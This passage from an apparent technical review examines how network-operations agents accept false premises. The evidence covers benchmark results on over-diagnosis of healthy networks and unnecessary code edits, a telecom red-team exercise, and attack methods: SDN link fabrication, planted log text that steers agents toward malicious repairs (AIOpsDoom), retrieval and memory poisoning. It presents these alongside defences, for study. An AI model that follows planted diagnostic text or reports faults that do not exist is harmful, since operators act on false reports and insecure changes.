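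The names in PhantomBench have a similar structure. Jung and Gonen joined a common pattern, such as "Battle for", to a more specific word taken from another name. Human raters found these names about as plausible as those of rare real things. The models also treated the two groups similarly. Across 64 combinations of model, question and dataset, abstention on nonexistent things correlated more strongly with abstention on rare real things (0.755) than with abstention on common ones (0.322).

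This is a problem for a network agent because almost every cell an operator owns is rare in the model's training data. The real cell NORTH-3 is no more familiar from training than the invented NORTH-4, so the model can't use unfamiliarity to tell them apart. A model that became more cautious about unfamiliar names would also abstain more often on real equipment. Jung and Gonen saw signs of this: the models that abstained most on invented things also tended to abstain more on real ones. None of these experiments varied the numbering of a series, so they don't show how much more believable a fourth cell becomes when there are already three numbered ones.

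Training on telecom text may not help much either. *Hallucination-aware Optimization for Large Language Model-empowered Communications* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists limited domain knowledge among the causes of hallucination in this field, and reports that further training on a telecom dataset raised a model's rate of correct answers by 20.6%. But specialist training had mixed results in PhantomBench. One medical model hallucinated much less than its general counterpart on made-up medical terms (47.2% against 90.1%), while another medical model and a legal model did worse than their general counterparts.

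### When the context and the training disagree

A model uses both what it learned in training and its context, the text it has been given for the current task, and either can wrongly override the other. In *Can LLMs Understand Computer Networks?*, Donadel, Marchiori and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT a network in which two devices shared one subnetwork, a block of addresses whose devices can communicate directly. Although the prompt included the size of the block, ChatGPT placed the devices in two subnetworks, one of which did not exist, probably because their addresses resembled a more common arrangement with smaller blocks.

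A language model can also follow its context when the context is wrong. Madiraju altered one intermediate number in a worked solution and asked a small model to continue. The model flagged the altered number only 34% of the time, even though it could have checked the number against the original problem. When the alteration came late in the solution, the model reached the correct answer in 34.5% of cases, compared with 97.9% when the number was missing.

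What a model learned in training will rarely contradict a claim about a particular cell. The conflict is then between two parts of the context, such as a ticket that mentions NORTH-4 and an inventory that omits it. The model has to identify which source is authoritative about what exists, and general training gives it little reason to rank one operator's records above other text.

### Deference to the person asking

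People usually accept a speaker's harmless assumptions because challenging every one would slow conversation. Madiraju notes that a model that does the same is being cooperative in the ordinary sense. The habit becomes a problem when the speaker has no authority over the matter. For example, a customer can report dropped calls, but the model shouldn't rely on that customer to establish which cells the operator owns.

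*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) measured how accuracy on false claims changed as the user took them more firmly for granted, on a scale from 0 to 4. With reasoning switched off, GPT-OSS 20B fell from 72.7% at the lowest level to 15.5% at the highest. With a medium amount of reasoning, it fell from 78.8% to 29.6%. Qwen 3 8B fell less, from 80.0% to 55.2% with reasoning on. These results don't show whether the models defer to the user or just continue the text in line with the question. A ticket writer's confidence may also have less effect on an agent with tools, since accuracy in FaulT-Bench depended mainly on how much of the ticket the agent could verify.

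### Inventing links in a known network

Donadel and colleagues also ran an early test on actual network maps in 2024. They gave six models a complete description of a network and asked up to 13 questions about it, ten times each. One network had two devices, another had three routers, and the largest had twelve devices joined by 15 subnetworks. The best model, Microsoft's Bing Copilot, averaged 79.3% overall, but its score fell from 8.9 out of ten on the smallest network to 6.9 on the largest. Llama 2 averaged 3.7.

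Donadel and colleagues found that models sometimes made up links between devices in the largest network, a finding that Marques and colleagues cite. The study also shows that accuracy fell as networks grew. It does not show that made-up links became steadily more common, because Donadel and colleagues did not count them at each network size.

Copilot's accuracy also depended on the type of question. When asked whether two unconnected devices in the largest network had a direct link, it correctly said no every time. But it also said no every time about two directly linked devices, so the correct answers may reflect a bias towards "no". It scored only 1.5 out of 10 when asked to trace a path between two devices, which requires naming a series of links, and it often made the path invalid by inventing a link. Asking it to explain the relevant connections raised the score to 8, though some wrong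 answers still came with convincing explanations in which only one link was false.

These results are now mostly of historical interest. The models were versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and small open models, and they had to work out everything from a description pasted into the prompt. A network agent in 2026 can ask a controller for the path or run a program over the topology, which removes much of the need to follow links through text. Tools can also supply the missing closed-world answer. Jung and Gonen noticed, but did not measure, that commercial chatbots often abstained on invented names after searching the web, probably because the search found no matches. A network inventory should give a clearer result than a web search, provided the agent treats an empty result as evidence that the element does not exist.

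### Do stronger models fix the problem?

Newer models are often better at rejecting false premises. On factual tests generated with *IRB* (2026), GPT-5 scored far above GPT-4.1 in most categories of false-premise question, though still below its own scores on valid questions. Madiraju found that when the premise concerned someone in the problem, the effect of usable premises shrank from 30 percentage points in the smallest Gemma model to 12 in the largest, but did not disappear at any size tested.

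Larger models do not reliably hallucinate less. In PhantomBench, Qwen 3 improved with size up to 14 billion parameters but was much worse at 32 billion, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama hallucinated far more than the 8-billion one on most questions. The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning helps. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a longer reasoning budget left abstention unchanged or made it worse in one model. In the 2026 study of presuppositions, however, turning reasoning on helped every model with results reported for both settings, and in PhantomBench, GPT-OSS hallucinated less with medium reasoning than with low. These results may differ because training for correct answers encourages guessing, while extra time to reason gives some models a better chance to detect a false premise.

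Instructions also have mixed effects. Kirichenko and colleagues increased abstention with a general instruction that described when not to answer. Madiraju told one small model to label each question "answer", "ask" or "reject" before replying, and its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8% to 39.2%. The share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected also fell, from 30% to 5%.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that no model will ever answer every question correctly, but that hallucination is avoidable in principle because a model can abstain when uncertain. That seems right, and it applies to NORTH-4, because a model of any strength can say it has not found the cell. Greater general knowledge won't help it determine whether the cell exists. The most capable models in these experiments date from 2025, and newer ones may well abstain more often. None of the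 experiments gave a model both a live inventory and a ticket that contradicted the inventory.

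## How do network agents respond to reports of faults that are not there?

When a ticket reports a fault that does not exist, network agents usually find that the reported symptom is absent, but they often keep looking and blame something harmless. The main evidence is FaulT-Bench, in which Tseng and colleagues gave three agents a running network, tools to inspect it, and a ticket that might be wrong. When the network was healthy, the agents reported a fault in 17% of diagnoses with ordinary technical tickets and 47% with the vaguest ones.

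### How FaulT-Bench works

FaulT-Bench has 200 scenarios on eight emulated networks of 4 to 32 devices. Five reproduce practice labs published by network engineers, and three come from NIKA, an existing test environment for network agents. Every device runs real networking software, and only the hardware and cables are virtual.

In 80 scenarios, the network has a real fault and the ticket describes its symptoms accurately. In 72, the network is healthy but the ticket reports a fault, such as a failed service or an unreachable office. The other 48 have a real fault, but the ticket blames a healthy device in 24 of them and gives the wrong cause in the other 24. Tseng and colleagues wrote all the tickets by hand. They checked in advance that the part reported as broken in each healthy network worked, and they documented deliberate restrictions, such as blocks on traffic between offices, so that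 nobody would count these as faults.

Each agent received the ticket and an accurate overview of the network's devices and connections. It had up to 20 turns and the same 22 tools, which included connectivity tests, routing-table queries and shell commands. It could not open the emulator's configuration files, so it had to inspect the running devices. At the end, it had to state whether anything was wrong, name the faulty device, explain the cause and propose a repair.

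Two of the agents, Claude Code and SADE, use Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Code is Anthropic's general coding agent and has only the 22 tools. SADE is a specialist troubleshooting agent that adds helper scripts and written guides to particular kinds of fault. Comparing the two therefore isolates the effect of the guides and scripts. The third agent, ReAct, differs from both in its model, GPT-5, and its design, a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls.

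The outcome score for a diagnosis is

$$\text{outcome} = 0.7\,D + 0.3\,X,$$

where $D$ is the accuracy of the diagnosis and $X$ is the quality of the explanation, each from 0 to 1. In one scenario, a computer has the wrong subnet mask, a setting that tells it which addresses are on its local network, and so it can't reach its gateway. An agent earns the first 0.7 by meeting requirements such as naming the computer and the mask, and the other 0.3 by explaining why the mask cuts off the gateway. A fully correct diagnosis always scores at least 0.7 and a wrong one at most 0.3, however well the agent explains it. Another language model, GPT-5 mini, does the grading. An average of 0.82 does not mean that 82% of diagnoses were correct, so the rate of over-diagnosis (reporting a fault in a healthy network) is easier to interpret.

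### What the agents concluded

Tseng and colleagues ran each agent three times on every scenario, for 1,800 runs in all. The repeats were needed because the score changed by at least 0.5 between runs for 8% of the agent-scenario pairs. The table gives the average scores for accurate tickets and for false tickets about healthy networks.

| Agent | Outcome, accurate tickets | Outcome, false tickets | Over-diagnosis | Runs without an answer, false tickets |
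|---|---|---|---|---|
| SADE | 0.912 | 0.745 | 24% | 3% |
| ReAct | 0.941 | 0.848 | 16% | 3% |
| Claude Code | 0.942 | 0.870 | 11% | 8% |
| All three | 0.932 | 0.820 | 17% | 5% |

The over-diagnosis rates exclude runs in which an agent used up its turns without answering. When those runs are included, Claude Code's lead over ReAct almost disappears. Claude Code correctly found nothing wrong in 177 of 216 runs, ReAct in 176 and SADE in 159.

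The agents did worst when there was no real fault to find. Tickets that blamed the wrong device or gave the wrong cause for a real fault did little harm. The average outcome was 0.957 for the wrong device and 0.911 for the wrong cause, and most of the proposed repairs were right. A real fault leaves evidence, such as a missing route or a stopped program, and the agents followed that evidence even when the ticket contradicted it.

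Most earlier tests could not have shown whether an agent checks a ticket or trusts it. If every scenario contains a fault and every ticket is accurate, both kinds of agent can reach the same diagnosis.

### Why they keep looking

Tseng and colleagues conclude from the agents' tool-call records that the agents correctly disproved the reported symptom, then kept probing until they found a real but harmless condition to present as the cause, such as an unused port that someone had switched off. The agents' only error was calling that condition a fault.

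This explains how SADE could over-diagnose most often yet have the best reasoning score on the same healthy networks, at 0.933 against 0.892 for Claude Code and 0.845 for ReAct. That score measures whether the collected evidence supports the agent's claims, whether its inferences follow, and whether it rules out alternatives. A false diagnosis from SADE could therefore mislead an engineer who judges a report by the quality of its evidence, since the report may cite real readings from real devices.

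*SADE* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that first tests whether every computer can reach every other. If it finds a symptom, it matches the symptom to a family of faults and opens one of 15 guides. If it finds none, it scans the network more deeply, starting with the basic connections between devices and moving up through routing to individual services. This design makes a long search likely. The deeper scan is sensible when a fault exists, because a spare route can hide a broken one from a reachability test. On 523 incidents with real faults, SADE had an F1 score of 0.77 for identifying root causes, compared with 0.55 for Claude Code and 0.40 for ReAct. Both missed causes and wrongly named ones lower F1. On a healthy network, however, each extra scan is another chance to find something that looks suspicious. According to Tseng and colleagues, all three agents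 lacked a criterion for concluding from evidence that no fault exists.

Coding agents have a similar problem. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 reports of bugs that were already fixed. The right response was to leave the code alone, but the agents made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases. Some never tried to reproduce the bug, and others found that it was gone but edited the code anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model inside SADE and the FaulT-Bench version of Claude Code, left the code alone 65% of the time. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) also reports that all four models it tested routinely acted on bugs that no longer existed.

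Gloaguen and colleagues attribute the unnecessary edits to a bias towards action, probably from training on tasks that always require a change. Their experiments with GPT-5.4 mini support this, and apparently the instructions had to present doing nothing as a success. Telling the model to reproduce the bug first reduced how often it correctly did nothing, from 60.5% to 47.5% of cases. Telling it to reproduce the bug and then either fix it or leave the code alone raised the share to 88.5%. More reasoning effort made no significant difference.

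That remedy may not transfer fully to networks, because the FaulT-Bench answer form already let agents report that nothing was wrong. It also made Sonnet 4.6 less likely to edit code that still needed work after a bad earlier fix. The model made a meaningful edit in only 29.3% of these cases, and in 18.7% when the instructions allowed it to do nothing. A network agent under similar instructions might dismiss more false tickets but also more real faults, including ones that an earlier repair had only partly fixed.

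### How the wording of a ticket changes the answer

To study the effect of wording, Tseng and colleagues rewrote each of the 72 false tickets in five ways and left the networks unchanged. In one scenario, the original ticket reports that an office's gateway drops out at random for a few seconds, and names a particular router port as the suspected cause. All six versions describe the same imaginary problem. The agents worked through each rewritten set twice.

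In the first ticket in the main comparison, an excitable, non-technical writer gives the gateway's address, states with certainty that the router port is failing and asks for a repair. The agents over-diagnosed in 16% of their answers to this ticket, about the same as for the technical original (17%). Plain or emotional language evidently does not increase over-diagnosis by itself.

The next version keeps the urgency and all the addresses, but the writer no longer claims to know the cause. They suggest only that something near the port must be going wrong and name no specific repair. Over-diagnosis rose to 35%. The last version also removes the addresses and device names, so the writer says only that the connection keeps dropping and that something must be wrong with whatever the site connects to. Over-diagnosis reached 47%.

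| Ticket about a healthy network | Over-diagnosis, share of answers | No answer, share of runs | Mean outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical original | 17% | 5% | 0.820 |
| Non-technical, definite cause | 16% | 9% | 0.820 |
| Same, certainty withdrawn | 35% | 19% | 0.638 |
| Same, identifiers removed as well | 47% | 22% | 0.497 |
| Hesitant, no cause given | 31% | 11% | 0.675 |
| Same, in a confident tone | 28% | 13% | 0.714 |

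The last two rows help separate the effect of a confident tone from that of a definite claim. Both versions of the ticket contain the same identifiers and neither names a cause, but one is apologetic and the other demanding. Over-diagnosis was 31% for the apologetic version and 28% for the demanding one, a difference small enough to be chance. Tone alone seems to matter little, but a specific claim that the agents could test helped them.

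The increase from 16% to 35% may not be due only to withdrawing the certainty, because that change also made the accusation less precise and removed the request for a repair. An agent can check whether a specific port is failing, but it's much harder to check whether "something around" the port is wrong. I expect the loss of precision to matter more than the writer's doubt, although the experiment cannot separate them.

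A definite false claim is easier to refute because one test can settle it. If the ticket blames a port and the port has been stable all day, the claim is wrong. A vague ticket claims only that something is wrong somewhere, and to refute that, an agent would have to check everything. The more it checks, the likelier it is to find an oddity. If each check had an independent probability $q$ of turning up something odd but harmless, the chance of at least one such find in $k$ checks would be

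$$1-(1-q)^k.$$

If $q$ is 3%, that probability is 33% for 13 checks and 60% for 30. The 3% is only an illustration, but the numbers of checks come from Claude Code, which averaged 13 tool calls per answered run on accurate tickets and 30 on tickets without identifiers.

Being able to check easily also helps agents reject false bug reports. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the program's change history and ready-made test environment, Sonnet 4.6 correctly left the code alone in 50% of cases, down from 65%.

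The earlier figure of 14.5 percentage points for the effect of phrasing compares the technical original with the hesitant ticket. Across all six versions, the average outcome varied by 32 points.

### Runs that end without an answer

An agent that searches a healthy network for too long can also run out of turns. This happened in 5% of runs with the original false tickets and in 22% of runs with tickets that had neither certainty nor identifiers. The over-diagnosis rates exclude these runs and can therefore give a misleading picture of an individual agent.

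On the vaguest tickets, Claude Code answered only about half the time, and 74% of its answers reported a nonexistent fault. Roughly 38% of all its runs on these tickets therefore ended in a false diagnosis, 49% in no diagnosis and 13% in the correct conclusion that the network was healthy, compared with about 77% correct on the definite non-technical tickets. By the same calculation, the share of correct runs fell from 77% to 61% for SADE and from 75% to 51% for ReAct.

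SADE's specialist material made it worse than Claude Code on well-written false tickets and much better on vague ones. A fixed procedure probably gives an agent somewhere to start when the ticket does not. Tseng and colleagues suggest that calibration could in principle correct SADE's false-alarm rate, which was fairly constant at 20% to 34% across all six versions, but they did not test this.

A run without an answer is safer than a false diagnosis in one respect, since it doesn't send an engineer to repair a healthy device. But somebody still has to deal with the ticket, and the search costs money. Across the whole study, 366 of 3,960 runs (9%) ended without an answer, and they accounted for 23% of the US$1,525 bill. For Claude Code, such runs made up 36% of spending. The sums are small, but they show that a false ticket can consume an operator's resources even if the agent never accepts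 it.

### Telecom falsehoods and TelecomGPT

Participants in a red-team exercise at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona in March 2025 tried to deceive systems to find their weaknesses, whereas the FaulT-Bench tickets were not written to defeat the agents. The GSMA, a trade association for mobile operators, organised the exercise with Khalifa University and the testing company SelectStar. One target was TelecomGPT, the university's language model for telecoms.

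*Building Trust in Telecom AI* (Bariah, 2025) describes a set of 25 misinformation prompts meant to make the model agree with false statements about telecom technology and history. Bariah reports about 40 participants in the red team challenge, while VentureSquare's *SelectStar Ends 'Global AI Red Team Challenge' at MWC25* (2025) reports about 100 attendees. Participants did not know which model they were attacking, according to MWC Barcelona's *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*. They rotated between models in 25-minute sessions, and an attack counted as successful if two of three judges approved it, under the rules in GSMA's *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*.

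The published accounts do not give the share of all attempts that succeeded. The organisers presumably had the totals, because the rules used each participant's success rate to break ties. Bariah reports how the successful attacks divided by subject.

| Kind of false claim | Share of successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Other, including loosely worded technical claims | 43.5% |
| Historical information | 20.5% |
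| Radio frequencies | 19.4% |
| Performance | 13.3% |
| Claimed authority to override the model's rules | 2.5% |

These figures are shares of the successful attempts, not success rates. If half of all attempts had fallen into the "other" category, for example, its 43.5% share of the successes would mean that such attempts worked less often than average. Claimed authority accounts for 2.5% of the successes. Bariah calls prompts of this type powerful, which could still be true if few people tried them or if the judges put some of them in other categories.

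The accepted falsehoods included claims that Bluetooth is a standard for NB-IoT (a cellular technology for simple connected devices) and that 5G removes the need for fibre-optic networks. Bariah, in *Cybersecurity Awareness Month*, adds claims that Wi-Fi 6 operates at 3.5 GHz and that the 5G core cannot use cloud-native software. Each claim combines real telecom terms into a false statement, much as a plausible name for a nonexistent cell combines real parts.

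Bariah also observed that absolute statements seemed to push TelecomGPT towards agreement. This appears to conflict with FaulT-Bench, where agents rejected definite claims more easily. One likely reason is that the FaulT-Bench agents could test a claim against a network, while TelecomGPT seems to have answered from memory, since Bariah recommends giving it a way to look up facts. Bariah's observation also comes from a contest that had no pairs of prompts differing only in certainty.

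The organisers repeated the exercise in March 2026 with TelecomGPT and models from SK Telecom, LG Uplus, AT&T and NetoAI. VentureSquare's *SelectStar to Host Global AI Red Team Challenge at MWC 2026* (2026) reports that 78 people submitted results, but the organisers published no rankings and intended the findings for the companies' own use.

### From a false fault to a false device

FaulT-Bench shows that a false ticket can lead an agent with working tools to a false diagnosis. The rates come from tests of three agents, limited to 20 turns, on small networks without cells or slices. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote the tickets themselves because real helpdesk reports are hard to obtain. An attacker could choose the wording that works best, so the results for vague tickets may reflect the risk better than the average for ordinary ones.

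A vague ticket that names no equipment may cause a false alarm, but the agent then chooses what to blame. To make the agent believe in a particular nonexistent router, the attacker has to identify that router, which gives the agent something to check.

Every device in the FaulT-Bench tickets existed, and every agent had an accurate overview of the network. A ticket about an invented router would have contradicted that overview, and on a network of 32 devices an agent might well have noticed the contradiction. A large operator's agent would have to look the router up among far more devices.

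A connectivity test can disprove a false fault report about a real device, but it can mislead an agent if the device does not exist. If a ticket claims that a working gateway is down, the agent can send it a test message, and a reply disproves the claim. If the ticket claims that a nonexistent router is down, the test message gets no reply, just as the agent would expect if a real router had failed. More connectivity tests would only strengthen the false belief. To avoid this, the agent has to confirm that the router exists before it treats the missing reply as evidence of a fault.

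## How can an attacker plant a false element in the agent's evidence?

An agent can reliably confirm that a router exists only if the evidence is genuine, and an attacker may be able to tamper with the records, logs, documents and memories that the agent consults. The oldest well-documented example of such tampering did not involve a language model.

### A false link in the controller's map

In a software-defined network, a central controller sets how switches (devices that pass packets between machines) forward traffic. The controller usually maps the links between switches automatically. It gives switch A a discovery packet labelled with A's identity and one of A's ports. A sends the packet out of that port, and the neighbouring switch B receives it and returns it to the controller, which then records a link from A to B.

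*Poisoning Network Visibility in Software-Defined Networks* (Hong, Xu and colleagues, 2015) pointed out that this inference is sound only if the packet is genuine and has travelled only through switches. The controllers of the time enforced neither condition properly. An attacker who had taken over an ordinary computer on the network could forge a discovery packet, or relay a genuine one between two switches that had no direct connection. Either way, the controller recorded a link that did not exist. All eight open-source controllers in the study had this weakness.

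The false links affected real traffic. Controllers often switch off redundant ports to stop packets from circulating forever. In one experiment, a false link made a working port look redundant, so the controller shut it down and the users behind it lost their connection. In another, the controller treated the false link as a shortcut and routed traffic along it, which let the attacker read that traffic. These attacks fit the definition of hallucination exploitation except that the decision-maker was an ordinary program rather than a language model. The second experiment also shows that a connectivity test can miss a false link, because the attacker's computer would forward the test message to its destination.

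A digital signature on each discovery packet stops forgeries but not relays, because a relayed packet is genuine. Hong and colleagues therefore built TopoGuard, which also monitors the other traffic from each port. A port that emits traffic typical of an ordinary computer should not be returning discovery packets. They acknowledged that an attacker could evade this check by silencing the computer's other traffic. Skowyra, Xu and colleagues later analysed TopoGuard and a similar defence, Sphinx, and presented two new attacks.

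*Manipulating OpenFlow Link Discovery Packet Forwarding for Topology Poisoning* (2024) describes a control-side attack in which a malicious application, or a second controller in the same cluster, adds forwarding rules that send genuine discovery packets to the wrong switch. The attack requires no forged packets or compromised computer, and no defence at the time stopped it.

*Rethinking Software-Defined Networking Link Discovery with Dynamic Randomization* (Chen, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) examined five open-source controllers and ten discovery protocols, and found that each was still open to at least one form of link fabrication. The paper proposes a protocol called ChameleonDisc, which randomises the discovery packets so that an attacker cannot recognise them, while the controller records where it sent each one. The protocol then checks the inferred links with probes that look like normal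 traffic. On a network with 252 links, it blocked the four known kinds of attack that depend on recognisable packets, and detected a more advanced relay in a median of about four seconds. It used 13 percentage points more processor capacity on average. ChameleonDisc assumes that the main controller is trustworthy and that every switch uses OpenFlow, a common standard for communication between controllers and switches.

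None of these studies connected a language model to the controller. But an agent that reads the topology from a poisoned controller would receive the false link along with the real ones, and asking the controller to confirm the link would produce the same answer. An operator that keeps a separate inventory of planned and installed links could notice the mismatch, as long as it doesn't update the inventory automatically from the controller.

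### Misleading text in telemetry

Link fabrication requires a foothold inside the network, but an outsider's text can reach an operator's logs, for instance in the record of a failed request. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (2026), tested whether such text could steer agents that run cloud software. ("AIOps" means the use of AI in IT operations.)

The attacker can use the target's public interface but has no special privileges and doesn't know which agent or model the operator runs. An automated tool, AIOpsDoom, sends faulty requests so that the resulting error records contain planted text. Enough errors also trigger an alert, which starts the agent. While looking for the cause of the errors, the agent reads the planted text, which contains a plausible but false explanation and a harmful repair. The attack assumes the defender has not prepared for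 it.

Pasquini and colleagues ran AIOpsDoom against three test applications: a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service. They used two agent designs, ReAct and Flash, and two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The attacker wanted the agent to add a malicious software source, downgrade to a software version with known security holes, or weaken a security setting. The researchers ran each combination five times, for a total of 180 trials. A trial counted as a success if another language model judged that the agent had proposed or carried out the attacker's repair. The researchers checked 20 of these judgements by hand and found no errors.

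The attack succeeded in 90% of trials, including 84% of those against GPT-4.1 and 96% of those against the older GPT-4o. Agent design made almost no difference to the success rate, but the application had a larger effect.

| Application | Attack success | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Social network | 97% | Many kinds of request left readable text in the logs |
| Online shop | 92% | A large volume of clean telemetry made the agent less likely to read a planted entry |
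| Hotel booking | 82% | Only web addresses reached the telemetry, and their encoding garbled the text |

The success rate given for the hotel service may be slightly too high. A separate breakdown lists 13 failures for that application, which would mean 78% success in 60 trials. Either rate is high for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

The planted text worked because it resembled a diagnosis. When Pasquini and colleagues replaced it with ten standard prompt injections, which are explicit instructions to abandon the task, none succeeded, and the agent identified about half as malicious. The false explanations completely evaded two of three prompt-injection detectors. In one demonstration, the agent also looked up the server's actual software version and added it to the false diagnosis, so an engineer reading the report would have seen a correct detail that the attacker had not supplied.

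#### A false cause is not a false element

The servers and errors in these tests were real, but the agent was wrong about what caused the errors and how to stop them. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that an outsider can plant a false belief through telemetry, but it doesn't measure how often an agent would accept an invented router or link.

Planting an element this way may be harder, because a request for something absent usually produces an error saying so, and the log would then contain both the false name and its refutation. The refutation may not be enough protection, however. In the demonstration, the application had recorded the planted explanation as the name of an unregistered user. The agent followed the repair advice in that name, although a careful reader would have found it odd for a username to contain such advice.

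An attacker might have more success by mentioning a nonexistent element in passing while explaining a real fault. For example, the attacker could use a false log entry to blame a site's slowness on a failed handover to a backup gateway that the site doesn't have. The agent would be investigating the slowness, so it would have less reason to check whether the gateway exists. Nobody appears to have tested this variant.

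#### Removing outside text from the logs

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield, which removes text written by outsiders before the agent sees it. The operator first runs a harmless version of the attack with a unique marker in place of the planted text, then searches all telemetry for the marker. Outsiders can write to any field where it appears. The software creates a template for each record that contains such a field. During normal operation, it replaces the untrusted fields with neutral labels, such as a numbered username. The same input always gets the same label, so the agent can still see, for example, that one user caused fifty errors. Human engineers can still read the original logs.

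The setup produced 84 templates for the social network, 132 for the shop and 12 for the hotel service. When the researchers repeated the attacks, none succeeded. The defence had little effect on ordinary work. On 12 fault-handling tasks with three runs each, the Flash agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without the defence and 17 with it. However, the test could have missed some kinds of useful information that the templates remove, because the agent failed half the runs even without the defence and the test covered only two of the three applications.

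AIOpsShield can fail if the setup overlooks a field or if a log has no regular structure. It also depends on the agent being able to do without text written by outsiders, which is mostly true for web logs but not for trouble tickets. A customer's ticket is almost entirely such text, and the agent needs it to learn what is wrong. Replacing every site and device name in a ticket with a label would remove the names of real elements along with the invented ones.

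#### When the source itself is compromised

Removing outsiders' text does nothing about a compromised device that sends false reports under its own name. Bilal and colleagues warn that such a device may supply misleading logs, counters or protocol events. They propose checking whether different kinds of telemetry agree. Let $\phi_m$, $\phi_t$ and $\phi_\ell$ summarise what the metrics, traces and logs indicate. The software accepts the evidence as consistent if

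$$d(\phi_m, \phi_t, \phi_\ell) \le \delta,$$

where $d$ measures their disagreement and $\delta$ is a threshold chosen from clean data. If a forged log mentions a router that has no counters or traffic, this check could expose it. It is less useful against an attacker who controls the device or collector that produces all three kinds of data. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that related sources can agree and still be wrong.

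*From Telemetry to Intelligence* (Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of data in open radio access networks, describes another route for mobile networks. An rApp can send policy guidance and supplementary information to the controller that hosts the xApps, and an xApp may use either in its decisions. A malicious rApp could therefore add a nonexistent cell to the information that another application or an agent relies on, without breaking into a base station. The survey lists malicious applications and data poisoning among known security concerns, but does not measure how often such an attack would work.

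### Documents that support one another

Many agents search a collection of manuals, incident reports and web pages and add the most relevant passages to the model's context. An attacker who can place documents in that collection may be able to make a false claim look like common knowledge. *Adversarial Hallucination Engineering* (2025) studies this in security operations centres, where analysts and software handle alerts about cyberattacks. The attacker has no access to the centre's systems or model but publishes material that the centre later collects.

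The attack uses groups of five documents. One makes a false claim, three repeat it in different words, and one appears to come from a reputable source. The preprint reports that the largest of three simulated models states something false 12.45% of the time when none of the ten passages it receives are false documents, and 61.84% of the time when five are. Averaged over the three models, the share of cases that lead to a harmful change in settings rises from 3.23% to 38.18%.

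These results come entirely from a simulation. Nobody gave any documents to a language model. For $h$ false documents, the program drew hallucinations at random with probability

$$p(h) = p_{\text{base}} + \alpha h + \beta \binom{h}{2},$$

where the author chose the baseline $p_{\text{base}}$, the effect $\alpha$ of each document and the extra effect $\beta$ of each pair. One document forms no pairs, three documents form three and five form ten. Adding a document to $h$ existing ones raises the probability by $\alpha + \beta h$, so each document adds more than the last whenever $\beta$ is positive. The steep rise is therefore an assumption of the simulation, and the experiment cannot confirm it.

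The proposed defence, Chain-of-Thought Attestation, sends a claim to a person for review if the model seems unsure of its wording, if the retrieved passages give the claim little support, or if the sources have a poor or conflicting reputation. With five false documents, the simulated defence reduces successful attacks from 22.71% to 10.22%, wrongly flags about 7% of cases and adds about 8% to response time. The program also used assumed probabilities for what the defence would catch, including a higher catch rate when there are more false documents. The opposite seems at least as plausible, because five documents that agree would make a claim look well supported and probably make the model more confident, and the one that seems reputable would help the claim pass the reputation check.

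The idea behind the attack is still reasonable, because engineers also tend to trust a claim that several documents repeat. Whether it works on a network agent depends largely on which documents the agent searches. An outsider can publish a false report about a type of router, and an agent that reads the web may find it. But few public pages describe which routers a particular operator owns, so to make the agent believe in a specific nonexistent router, the attacker would more likely need to edit the operator's internal documents or those of a supplier. Copies of a claim are not independent observations, so even five of them should not outweigh an inventory entry.

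### False beliefs in memory

A false log entry or document may mislead an agent only while the agent is reading it. If the agent saves its conclusion to memory, the belief can return long after the original evidence has gone. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a test of such attacks, writes the process as

$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t),$$

where $M_t$ is the memory after session $t$, $\tau_t$ is everything that happened in the session, and $U$ is the procedure that extracts, merges and stores information. In this test, the attacker cannot alter the memory software or anything a tool returns later. The false information has to survive $U$ by itself.

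Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested personal assistants that remember facts about their users. The attacker controlled a document or web page that the assistant read, and tried to make it save a false memory. Such an attack succeeds only if the assistant stores the memory, recalls it in a later conversation and acts on it:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{stored}) \times P(\text{recalled} \mid \text{stored}) \times P(\text{used} \mid \text{recalled}).$$

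Models differed widely in how often they completed the first step, storing the false memory. GPT-5.5 stored up to 99.8% of the false memories, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 from the 200 samples in the part of the test about agent actions. Once a model had recalled a false memory, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of evaluations. Across all three steps, with a separate program managing the memory, the attack changed the assistant's behaviour in 41.0% to 73.9% of evaluations of ordinary conversation. The attack text was explicitly designed to make the model save a memory, so these rates do not indicate how often an agent would save a false claim it merely came across.

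*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes agents that receive corrupted data through their tools and save it during normal work, and notes that few defences address this. For example, a network agent might read a log that mentions a nonexistent backup gateway and record the gateway in its notes. Cleaning the log afterwards would not remove the note, which would look like the agent's own earlier finding.

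In the *MemoryGraft* (2025) experiments, a small number of planted records made up a large share of what agents retrieved for related tasks. The records described supposedly successful past work and led agents to skip checks or reuse old results. The effect lasted until someone cleaned or rebuilt the memory. For a network agent, learning to skip the inventory lookup might be worse than remembering one nonexistent router, because the agent could then accept many other nonexistent routers.

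A memory can also mislead an agent by omitting a condition. *MemForm* (2026) gives an example about failed health checks in new software. The correct memory is an instruction to restart the service if no customers are using the new release, and otherwise to return to the old release. The poisoned version keeps only the instruction to restart the service. A similar omission could make an agent believe in a nonexistent element after reading a true statement. If the agent reads that a site will get a second router next spring but remembers only that the site has a second router, its belief will be false until the router arrives.

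### Names that an attacker can claim

Besides giving the agent a false description of the network, an attacker can wait for the model to invent something and then create it. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, call this HalluSquatting, by analogy with registering misspelled web addresses to catch people who make typing errors.

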